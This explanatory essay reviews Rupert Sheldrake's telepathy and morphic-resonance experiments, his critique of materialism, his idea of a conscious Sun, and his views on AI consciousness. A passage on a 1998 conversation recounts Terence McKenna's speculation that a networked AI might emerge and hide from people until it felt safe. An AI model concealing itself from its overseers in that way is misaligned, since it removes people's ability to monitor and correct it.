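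Sheldrake was right that an unlimited supply of back-up traces would make the trace theory untestable. But a memory spread over many cells should survive the loss of some of them, and neuroscientists have since looked for traces more directly. In 2012 a team at MIT tagged the brain cells that were active while mice learned to fear one cage. When the team used light to switch on the same cells in a different cage, the mice froze. Black and colleagues still call memory traces "elusive", and many details of how the brain stores memories are unsettled, but the experiment is hard to explain if those cells have no part in the memory. Sheldrake could reply that the light only retuned a receiver, as in his television analogy.

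Rose had first offered his laboratory for a test in 1981, and in 1990 the two men agreed on one. The abstracts in *Scientific Papers* (2018), a list of Sheldrake's publications, describe the procedure. Day-old chicks readily peck at small bright objects. Amanda Harrison, a student who did not know the purpose of the experiment, offered some chicks a small yellow light and others a chrome bead. Half an hour after they pecked, she injected the chicks that had pecked the light with lithium chloride, which made them mildly sick, and the others with harmless saline. Three hours later she offered each chick both objects, and most of those that had been sick avoided the light but not the bead.

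Ordinary learning explains that much. To test morphic resonance, Harrison repeated the procedure with new chicks on 37 days and timed how long they hesitated before their first peck, which came before any injection. Sheldrake predicted in writing that successive chicks would hesitate longer and longer before pecking the light, because they would resonate with earlier chicks that had been sick, and that the bead would show no such trend. Rose predicted no trend in the delay for the light, and no change in the difference between light and bead.

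There were trends, so Rose's prediction failed as he had worded it. Sheldrake concluded that the chicks' aversion to the light had grown relative to their aversion to the bead, with a probability of less than 1 percent that chance alone would produce such a result. Rose objected that some of the trends ran against Sheldrake's prediction and that Sheldrake had ignored the first days of data. He also appealed to floor and ceiling effects. For example, a chick can only peck so fast, so a delay already near its minimum can't fall much further.

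They agreed to send Sheldrake's analysis to Patrick Bateson, a Cambridge expert on chick behaviour. Bateson called Sheldrake's interpretation misleading and attributed the trends to an experimenter effect, a result caused by the experimenter's expectations or conduct rather than by what is being tested. Harrison did not know the hypothesis, so her expectations are an unlikely cause, but she became more practised at handling chicks. Suppose, for illustration, that this cut the average delay before pecking the bead from six seconds to four, while the delay for the light stayed at eight. The gap would double from two seconds to four, although no chick had become warier of the light. A growing difference between the two objects is therefore weaker evidence than a growing delay for the light itself.

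The agreement's main weakness, as Hlavac points out, is that Sheldrake and Rose fixed the design in advance but not all the details of the analysis. After eighteen months of discussion, Rose withdrew from their plan to write a joint paper. In 1992 the Italian journal *Rivista di Biologia* published an article by Sheldrake, a reply by Rose calling the hypothesis "disconfirmed", and Sheldrake's answer, "Rose refuted".

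Mikulecky (1996) reanalysed the measurements in *SHELDRAKE VERSUS ROSE* and found that they did not contradict Sheldrake's hypothesis. He also found cycles of roughly two weeks and a month in the pecking. With only 37 days of testing, a monthly cycle would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend, so the reanalysis provides little support for Sheldrake's hypothesis. A second run that swapped the roles of light and bead, with the analysis agreed beforehand, would have been more informative. Resonance should then have made the chicks warier of the bead, whereas Harrison's growing skill should have had much the same effect as before.

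### Jaytee

Sheldrake's *Seven Experiments That Could Change the World* (1994) encouraged ordinary people to do their own low-cost research. One of his subjects was the belief that pets know when their owners are on the way home. In a telephone survey in London, 52 per cent of dog owners and 24 per cent of cat owners said their animals did this.

Sheldrake studied whether dogs can anticipate their owners' return, mainly using Jaytee, whose owner, Pamela Smart, became his co-author. Smart's parents had noticed that Jaytee seemed to go to the window when she set off for home. Sheldrake and Smart began with notes on 96 of her outings, and on 82 of them Jaytee reacted at least ten minutes before she arrived. They then filmed more than 100 tests. In the strictest ones, Smart was at least seven kilometres away and came home at a randomly chosen time. Jaytee was at the window for 4 per cent of the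 main part of her absence and 55 per cent of the first ten minutes of her return journey.

At Sheldrake's invitation, the psychologists Richard Wiseman, Matthew Smith and Julie Milton ran four tests. They wanted a clear signal, so they checked whether Jaytee's first unexplained visit to the window came when Smart started for home. It did not, and in 1998 they reported that they had found no evidence for telepathy. Sheldrake complained that they had ignored most of their own film. He pointed out that in the three tests at Smart's parents' flat, Jaytee again spent a much larger share of the time at the window while she was returning.

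Wiseman and his colleagues explained that pattern without telepathy. A dog might settle down when its owner leaves, then go to the window more and more often as the hours pass. The last part of the film would then show the most waiting, whenever she came back. A very small p-value doesn't rule out this explanation, because it rules out only chance, and the dog's habit would be regular.

Sheldrake replied by comparing short and long absences. Jaytee began to wait early when Smart was coming back early, but was not yet at the window at the same point in long absences. On evenings when she did not return, his waiting did not increase over time. This counts against the simplest version of the habit explanation. But Blackmore noted that the twelve tests with random return times all lasted less than an hour, and that in earlier tests Jaytee may have responded to patterns in Smart's journeys. Jaytee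 also tended to start waiting shortly before Smart set off. Sheldrake takes this as a response to her intention to leave, but a dog that was getting restless could do the same. Random return times spread over a whole evening would better distinguish between the two explanations.

In ten filmed trials, a second dog, a Rhodesian ridgeback called Kane, spent an average of 26 per cent of the time at the window while his owner was returning and 1 per cent during the rest of her absence. The same pattern could arise if he waited at the window more the longer she was away. Sheldrake also tested N'kisi, a talking parrot, with his owner Aimée Morgana. While she looked at photographs on a different floor from the parrot, a camera recorded what he said. N'kisi named something in the picture in 23 of 149 trials, against about 12 expected by chance. The recordings were transcribed blind and the pictures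 were chosen at random, which makes this test more careful than most, but it involved only one bird and one owner.

### The sense of being stared at

From 2005 to 2010 Sheldrake directed the Perrott-Warrick Project, which uses money from Trinity College, Cambridge, to support research on unexplained human and animal abilities. By then he was working mainly with people. In a typical staring trial, a blindfolded person guesses whether someone behind them is staring at them or looking away, as set by a random sequence. The Psi Encyclopedia gives an overall success rate of 54.7 per cent in more than 30,000 trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

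Sheldrake found that people guessed better than chance when someone was staring at them and at about chance when nobody was. A habit of answering "yes" cannot alone produce this result, because someone who says "yes" 55 per cent of the time, regardless of what is happening, would be right in 55 per cent of the staring trials but only 45 per cent of the others, an average of 50 per cent.

David Marks and John Colwell found that some of Sheldrake's sequences had too many alternations and too few long runs to be random. People who guess also tend to alternate, so their guesses could match the sequence without any sense of being stared at. Participants who were told after each trial whether they were right could also learn the pattern. Sheldrake replied that trials using coin tosses and trials without feedback had also succeeded, but several independent experimenters found nothing beyond chance.

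Wiseman and Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist who expected a positive result, tried to find out why experimenters got different results from staring experiments. Each ran the same experiment in the same laboratory and measured the subjects' skin responses. Schlitz found an effect, but Wiseman did not. A later joint study found no effect for either of them.

### Who is calling?

The telephone experiments test the common experience of thinking of someone just before they ring. The participant names four possible callers, the experimenter picks one at random, and the participant guesses who it is before answering. Sheldrake and Stedall (2024) summarise the earlier results and add new ones in *A Comparison of Four New Automated Telephone Telepathy Tests*.

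| Test | Trials | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 volunteers, not filmed (2003) | 571 | 40% | 25% |
| Four selected people, filmed (2003) | 271 | 45% | 25% |
| Mobile phones, three callers (2015) | 2,080 | 41.8% | 33.3% |
| Mobile phones, two callers (2015) | 745 | 55.2% | 50% |
| Conference call, first version (2024) | 1,047 | 51% | 50% |
| Separate calls (2024) | 266 | 57% | 50% |

The largest positive result, with 869 correct answers in 2,080 trials, shows what the statistics can establish. If people were only guessing among three callers, the standard error would be

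√(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 2,080) ≈ 0.0103, or 1.03 percentage points

The observed rate is 8.4 points above chance, or about 8.2 standard errors (8.4 ÷ 1.03). Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. But the calculation relies on three assumptions it cannot test: that every caller was equally likely, that the receiver had no other clue and that the researchers counted every trial. The first WordleBot comparison was also more than eight standard errors from zero, but the result reversed when the comparison was repeated.

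The simplest alternative to telepathy is cheating, since friends can send each other a message. In *Automated Tests for Telephone Telepathy Using Mobile Phones*, Sheldrake, Smart and Avraamides (2015) considered cheating very unlikely on the basis of their data. They acknowledged that they had not supervised the participants and, as the Daily Grail quotes them, did not claim "compelling evidence for telepathy". Participants scored 43.8 per cent in unfinished tests, so they had not simply abandoned the ones that were going badly.

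Missed calls could also have raised the score. The system chose callers at random, but some did not respond, which ended the test early. In a hypothetical case where one friend responds nine times in ten and the other two six times in ten, the more reliable friend would make 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 43 per cent, of the calls that go through. A receiver who always named that friend would be right that often without telepathy or cheating. Researchers could check for this bias by comparing each receiver's guesses with how often each caller got through.

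To prevent missed calls in their 2024 experiments, Sheldrake and Stedall kept all three people on the line throughout. In three versions of this test, the success rate did not differ significantly from chance. When they went back to separate calls, the success rate rose to 57 per cent. They suggest that having everyone engaged in the test at once confused any telepathic influence. Missed calls could also explain the difference, and the experiments do not show which explanation is right.

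The filmed tests reduced the opportunity for cheating, but Reuters (2006) noted that only four people took part. Independent results are mixed. A small study at the University of Amsterdam was positive, and its researchers recommended further exploration, according to the Daily Grail's *Telephone Telepathy*. In lecture slides, Sheldrake (2025) also lists the University of Freiburg as a replication, but most participants there did not score significantly above chance. One woman did well and then got 24 of 60 further filmed trials right, compared with the 15 expected by chance. Those further trials are fair evidence about her, but they don't make the study as a whole a success.

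*Telecommunication Telepathy* (Sheldrake, Stedall and Tressoldi, 2025) combined the results of 26 experiments that used telephones, emails or text messages and found a success rate well above chance. Results from Sheldrake's group, which had done most of the studies, did not differ significantly from those of independent replications. Scores were higher when the caller and receiver were emotionally close. Telepathy might work best between such people, but they also know more about each other's habits and could collude more easily.

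In precognition versions of the test, participants guessed the caller before the system chose one, so nobody could leak the answer. They scored at chance. This result would be expected if telepathy exists and precognition does not, but also if ordinary leakage produced the successes in the telepathy tests.

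## The Science Delusion and his comments on consciousness and AI

Sheldrake thinks many scientists reject telepathy because of their philosophy, whatever the data show. He made this argument at length in *The Science Delusion* (2012), which came out in the United States as *Science Set Free*. In his view, materialism began as a useful assumption and hardened into a creed, which he divides into ten beliefs that he calls dogmas:

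1. Nature is mechanical.
2. Matter is unconscious.
3. The total amount of matter and energy is always the same.
4. The laws of nature are fixed.
5. Nature has no purpose.
6. All biological inheritance is material.
7. Minds are confined to brains.
8. Brains store memories as material traces.
9. Telepathy and similar phenomena are illusions.
10. Mechanistic medicine is the only kind that really works.

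Sheldrake turns each belief into a question and gives it a chapter. His own theory of morphic resonance depends on the answers, because it requires laws of nature that can change and a kind of inheritance and memory that is not material.

### Machines, matter and minds

In advaya's *Rethinking Consciousness*, a webinar for an online course based on the book, Sheldrake said that the universe is more like a growing embryo than a machine. It began small and hot, and has been expanding and forming new structures ever since. Organisms also form themselves, while people build machines. These differences are real, but self-organisation alone doesn't refute the mechanistic theory of life. A biologist who calls a cell a machine usually means that its parts and their interactions explain what it does, not that somebody assembled it. Snowflakes and hurricanes form themselves too, and physicists explain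 both without a guiding field.

Sheldrake's case against unconscious matter starts from the hard problem of consciousness. Someone could describe every nerve signal in a person looking at a tomato and still not explain why the person experiences red. Sheldrake says materialists can treat such experience only as a by-product of the brain or an illusion. He named the philosopher Patricia Churchland as arguing that people are not really conscious, which misstates her position. Churchland expects neuroscience to replace everyday concepts such as belief and desire, but she regards consciousness as a real brain process.

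Sheldrake prefers panpsychism, the view that some degree of mind or experience is a basic feature of nature. He presents its revival by philosophers such as Galen Strawson and Philip Goff as a sign that materialists are "jumping ship". Strawson, however, argued in 2006 that a consistent physicalist ought to be a panpsychist, because experience is itself physical. Panpsychists also have their own hard problem of explaining how billions of tiny experiences could add up to one person's.

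Sheldrake argues that minds are not confined to brains, citing his staring and telepathy experiments and ordinary vision. A tree looks as if it is out in the garden, not inside the viewer's head, and he infers that the mind reaches out to what it sees. But a face in a mirror looks as if it is behind the glass, where there may be only a wall, so where something appears to be is a poor guide to where the experience of it takes place. Some philosophers also extend the mind beyond the brain, but without relying on telepathy or a mind that reaches out in vision. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook, used through ordinary reading and writing, can be part of a forgetful person's memory.

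### Does science need materialism?

The main objection to the book is that scientists can follow their method without accepting a creed. In his own telephone experiments, Sheldrake chooses callers at random, counts correct guesses about who is calling and compares the total with chance, and none of these steps requires him to decide whether minds are physical. Some of the ten dogmas he lists are also conclusions that scientists reached by measurement. Physicists believe in the conservation of energy because it has survived many tests, and they already debate how far it applies to an expanding universe.

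Sheldrake told Beshara Magazine (2019) that science itself has gone beyond the dogmas in all ten areas. If so, they cannot have held it back very firmly. He replies that most people believe them without looking at the evidence, and that scientists are fallible people who compete for grants and publish their best results. He cites the replication crisis, in which researchers could not reproduce many published findings. In psychology, a 2015 project repeated 100 studies and got a statistically significant result in only 36 per cent. Sheldrake went too far when he told advaya that most papers in most fields fail to replicate, since nobody has tested most fields. Publication bias is as much a danger for telepathy research as for any other research.

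Sheldrake has a better case when he criticizes which questions get money and attention. A young biologist who proposed to study telepathy would probably struggle to find a job. Prejudice may be part of the reason, but so is a long record of results that other laboratories could not repeat.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The philosopher Mary Midgley welcomed it in the *Guardian*, agreeing with Sheldrake that current materialism rests on "muddled, outdated notions of matter", but did not commit herself to morphic resonance. Graham Lawton of *New Scientist* complained of "woolly credulousness" and said Sheldrake embraced fringe ideas uncritically. They differed partly because Midgley was judging Sheldrake's criticism of materialism and Lawton was judging the ideas he would replace it with, so both could be right.

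### The TEDx talk

Sheldrake summarised *The Science Delusion* on 12 January 2013 at TEDxWhitechapel, a volunteer-run London event licensed by the lecture organisation TED. The biologists Jerry Coyne and PZ Myers objected to the video. In March TED removed it from the TEDx YouTube channel and posted it on TED's own blog with a warning. TED said its science advisers doubted that the ten dogmas fairly described what scientists assume, and saw little evidence for morphic resonance.

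TED had first accused him of specific errors, including the claim that scientists ignore variations in constants such as the speed of light. Sheldrake disputed the charges and TED struck them out. He had said in the talk that published values for the speed of light fell by about 20 kilometres per second between 1928 and 1945 and then rose again. The published values did change this way, but the usual explanation is that experimenters shared sources of error and stopped looking for mistakes once their results agreed with the accepted figure.

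Sheldrake also complained that the advisers were anonymous. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI will Not Become Conscious* (2023) gives his side of the dispute and says TED took the talk "out of circulation" after two materialists protested. That overstates what happened, because anyone could still watch it on TED's site. TED was entitled to add a warning, but it handled the matter badly by publishing accusations that it then withdrew.

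### A conscious Sun

Sheldrake saw no reason to limit consciousness to animals if matter is not unconscious. In *The Evolutionary Mind* (1998), a public conversation with two friends, he had already imagined a solar mind that attends to the planets, other stars and the purpose of the galaxy. He developed the idea in *Is the Sun Conscious?*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in April 2021.

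Sheldrake begins with panpsychism, which he thinks allows self-organising systems of any size, including stars, to have experiences. He looks to electromagnetism for a physical basis for a star's mind. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has proposed that the brain's electromagnetic field is conscious. Nerve cells produce this field, which in turn affects voltage-sensitive channels in their membranes. Because the field spreads through space, it could join the activity of many cells into one experience. The Sun also has complex and constantly changing electromagnetic fields, so Sheldrake suggests that they might support a mind.

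He proposes that such a mind could regulate the Sun's body and the solar system through flares and coronal mass ejections, which are huge eruptions of magnetised gas. It could sense events among the planets through the field that fills the solar system, and might communicate with other stars.

Each step is only a possibility, so the argument gets weaker with every step. Panpsychism leaves open which collections of matter have a single mind. McFadden's theory is a minority view even for brains, where researchers can compare electrical activity with what people report. Nobody has found a flare that looks like a response to anything, and physicists explain flares as releases of energy stored in twisted magnetic fields.

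A more specific problem with the proposed sense organ is that the solar wind sweeps magnetic disturbances near Earth away from the Sun. This wind is a stream of charged particles that carries the Sun's magnetic field outwards. Beyond about 20 solar radii, it moves faster than magnetic waves can travel through it, and Earth is at about 215 solar radii. Light can still travel inwards, but the Sun would need some way to detect and interpret it.

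Mind Matters is a news site run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Its article *Panpsychism* defends Sheldrake by arguing that anyone who expects computers to become conscious can't dismiss a conscious Sun out of hand. But people who take machine consciousness seriously usually point to behaviour such as conversation and reasoning, and the Sun does nothing comparable. Sheldrake has the reverse difficulty, because he finds a conscious Sun plausible but not a conscious computer.

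### From 1998 to the protein-folding result

His comments on AI go back at least to that conversation, held on 6 June 1998 at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Terence McKenna, a writer on psychedelic plants, made the case for machine intelligence, arguing that formal logic can describe clear thinking, that computers run on the same logic, and that DNA is also a kind of code. He said people had now connected their computers into a network too complex to control. An intelligence might emerge from it, think far faster than humans and hide until it felt safe, though McKenna expected it to be more a companion than an enemy.

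The mathematician Ralph Abraham called this a "paranoid fantasy". He said that computers needed daily human maintenance and that he preferred a future in which people and machines evolved together.

Sheldrake told McKenna that he disagreed with every step of the argument. He said that treating logic as the essence of intelligence left out art, ethics, religion, the body and the senses, and that treating life as DNA code repeated the mechanistic biology he had rejected. He also cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that understanding involves something no ordinary computer program can do. In Sheldrake's summary, real intelligence makes jumps to a higher point of view, and sending more information through the web would not produce them.

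That last argument now looks weak as a claim about what computers can do, because AI systems now do original mathematics, the field from which Penrose drew his main examples. Whether they experience anything is a separate question, and Sheldrake's objection was in any case narrower than it sounded. He said that McKenna's case would be much stronger if there were quantum computers. According to the chapter list for Sheldrake's *Q&A with Brother David Steindl-Rast and audience*, he also discussed analog computers as a "possible framework for machine consciousness" at a workshop in August 2011. Analog computers represent quantities by continuously varying voltages instead of digits. In those years he seems to have doubted digital computers more than machines in general.

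After Google DeepMind succeeded in predicting the shapes of proteins, Sheldrake returned to AI in a podcast with the psychotherapist Mark Vernon. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Sheldrake and Vernon (2020) discussed whether the result revealed any deeper understanding of nature. The episode is dated 12/11/20, which must mean 11 December, because DeepMind announced the result on 30 November.

Protein folding was one of Sheldrake's favourite examples of something that genes do not explain. He had proposed that a protein finds its shape by resonance with earlier proteins of the same kind, and a program that could work out the shape from the sequence seemed to contradict this idea.

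DeepMind's AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. When two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so parts that vary together are probably close. The program combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures. In a blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is considered comparable to a laboratory measurement.

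AlphaFold's success shows that amino acid sequences, together with what biologists already know about other proteins, contain enough information to predict the shapes of many proteins. It predicts the finished structure but doesn't show the order in which the parts fold, how long they take or why some chains misfold. Sheldrake could therefore say that it doesn't explain how proteins fold, and even that a program trained on past proteins resembles his own theory of morphic resonance. But AlphaFold's information about past proteins comes from a database, while Sheldrake proposes that past forms influence present ones directly, without any stored record.

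Designed proteins are a better test of his idea. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory designed Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. When the team made it, it folded almost exactly as the computer model predicted. Top7 had no predecessors to resonate with, so at least one protein can fold into a complicated shape without them.

In the rest of the conversation, Sheldrake and Vernon contrasted AI with emotional and spiritual intelligence, and considered what people lose sight of when AI dominates their imagination. This included what people know through having a body and whatever lies beyond thought, such as pure consciousness, a state of awareness without particular content that some meditators describe. The published description lists these themes but doesn't specify which man held which view. The worries are about how people think of themselves, and would remain even if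 AI could do every intellectual task.

### What he says now

Sheldrake's fullest statement in his own words is in the advaya webinar, probably held on 7 March 2024, the date given in IONS's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2024). He said that AI collects huge amounts of information and makes predictions from it, and that a program can recognise a face without understanding emotions or how a face develops in the embryo. He also called AI "very stupid" and said that the promised driverless taxis had not arrived, but Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

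He placed the fear of an AI takeover in the tradition of Faust and Frankenstein, stories in which people's own creations or ambitions destroy them. He accepted that AI has dangers, but because he didn't think it would ever be conscious, he was "much less worried" that it would overwhelm humanity. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that pursues a goal can do harm whether or not it feels anything, just as a virus can.

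On 31 October 2025, Sheldrake republished the Santa Cruz conversation with a new introduction. In *Superintelligent AI ... The Weirdest Guest at the Dinner Party* (Sheldrake, 2025), he wrote that artificial systems now surpass people in speed, reach and memory, and that superintelligence had moved into the mainstream. He credited McKenna with having described something very like today's language models. He asked whether machine intelligence would repeat the limits of the mechanistic worldview or help people to rediscover parts of mind "that transcend machinery altogether". He left the question open, taking a milder tone than in 1998 or 2024.

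Sheldrake appears to have made no public statement on AI safety policy or regulation. His closest remarks are about politics and society. In 1998 he objected that the internet was tied to multinational companies and would not favour local economies or sustainable farming. In the webinar he mentioned disinformation and online echo chambers.

### Why the Sun and not a computer?

Sheldrake told advaya why he thinks computers are not conscious. He said that conscious minds choose among possibilities, that physics leaves some events in the brain undetermined, and that an "integrated field of consciousness" can select among the possible outcomes. Computers, he said, have only algorithms that imitate this randomness.

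But a language model also works with possibilities, in a sense. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and usually uses a random number to pick one. An engineer could take the random numbers from a quantum device instead of an algorithm, and the output would then be physically undetermined. Few people would think this had made the model conscious. Sheldrake would presumably agree, since he says that blind chance is not choice either. His distinction between brains and computers therefore depends on the field, and he hasn't shown that brains have such a field and computers lack one.

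He could make a stronger argument from the way chips work. Engineers design digital chips to read each voltage as 0 or 1 and ignore small fluctuations, whereas a slight influence may decide whether a nerve cell fires. A conscious field would therefore have much more to act on in a brain than in a digital computer. This argument would apply only to digital computers, which would fit his earlier interest in analog and quantum machines.

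Another possible ground is self-organisation. In Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Rupert Sheldrake Transcript*, a November 2018 interview, Sheldrake said that morphic fields do not make machines, tables and chairs, which are not self-organising and so have to be made in factories. The Sun, by contrast, regulates itself. If its core produces too little energy, the core contracts and heats up, which speeds up the reactions again. On this view, a computer's atoms might have some experience while the computer as a whole has none.

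This lets a panpsychist consistently separate the Sun from a laptop, but it isn't convincing. If chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would be as alive as any other, so having a maker can't be what matters. And a candle flame keeps itself going while its fuel lasts, which would make it a better candidate for a mind than the most capable AI system. Sheldrake may accept that, but he would still need a reason to attribute memories and intentions to the Sun and almost nothing to the flame.

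Sheldrake's paper on the Sun also mentions integrated information, a measure of how far a system's parts act as a single whole. Supporters of the theory behind this measure argue that ordinary digital chips score very low on it, whatever software they run. That would be a principled reason to deny that such chips have much consciousness. Nobody has calculated the figure for the Sun, however.

Doubts about conscious computers don't depend on panpsychism. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Anil Seth is a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who debated Sheldrake in 2023 on whether consciousness extends beyond brains. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, calls him a leading proponent of the materialist theory of consciousness. Seth and Sheldrake both think that comparing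 the brain to a computer leaves out something important about living things. For Seth, the missing part is the biology of a body that has to keep itself alive, which gives no reason to expect a mind in the Sun. He considers conscious AI very unlikely, while Sheldrake says he doesn't think it will ever happen.

Materialists disagree about whether chatbots are conscious. Sheldrake had named Richard Dawkins as perhaps the best-known defender of materialism. Olson (2026) reports in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* that Dawkins spent three days in May 2026 talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and came away believing it was conscious. Seth (2026), in *Dawkins*, replied that the chatbot was "just all talk".
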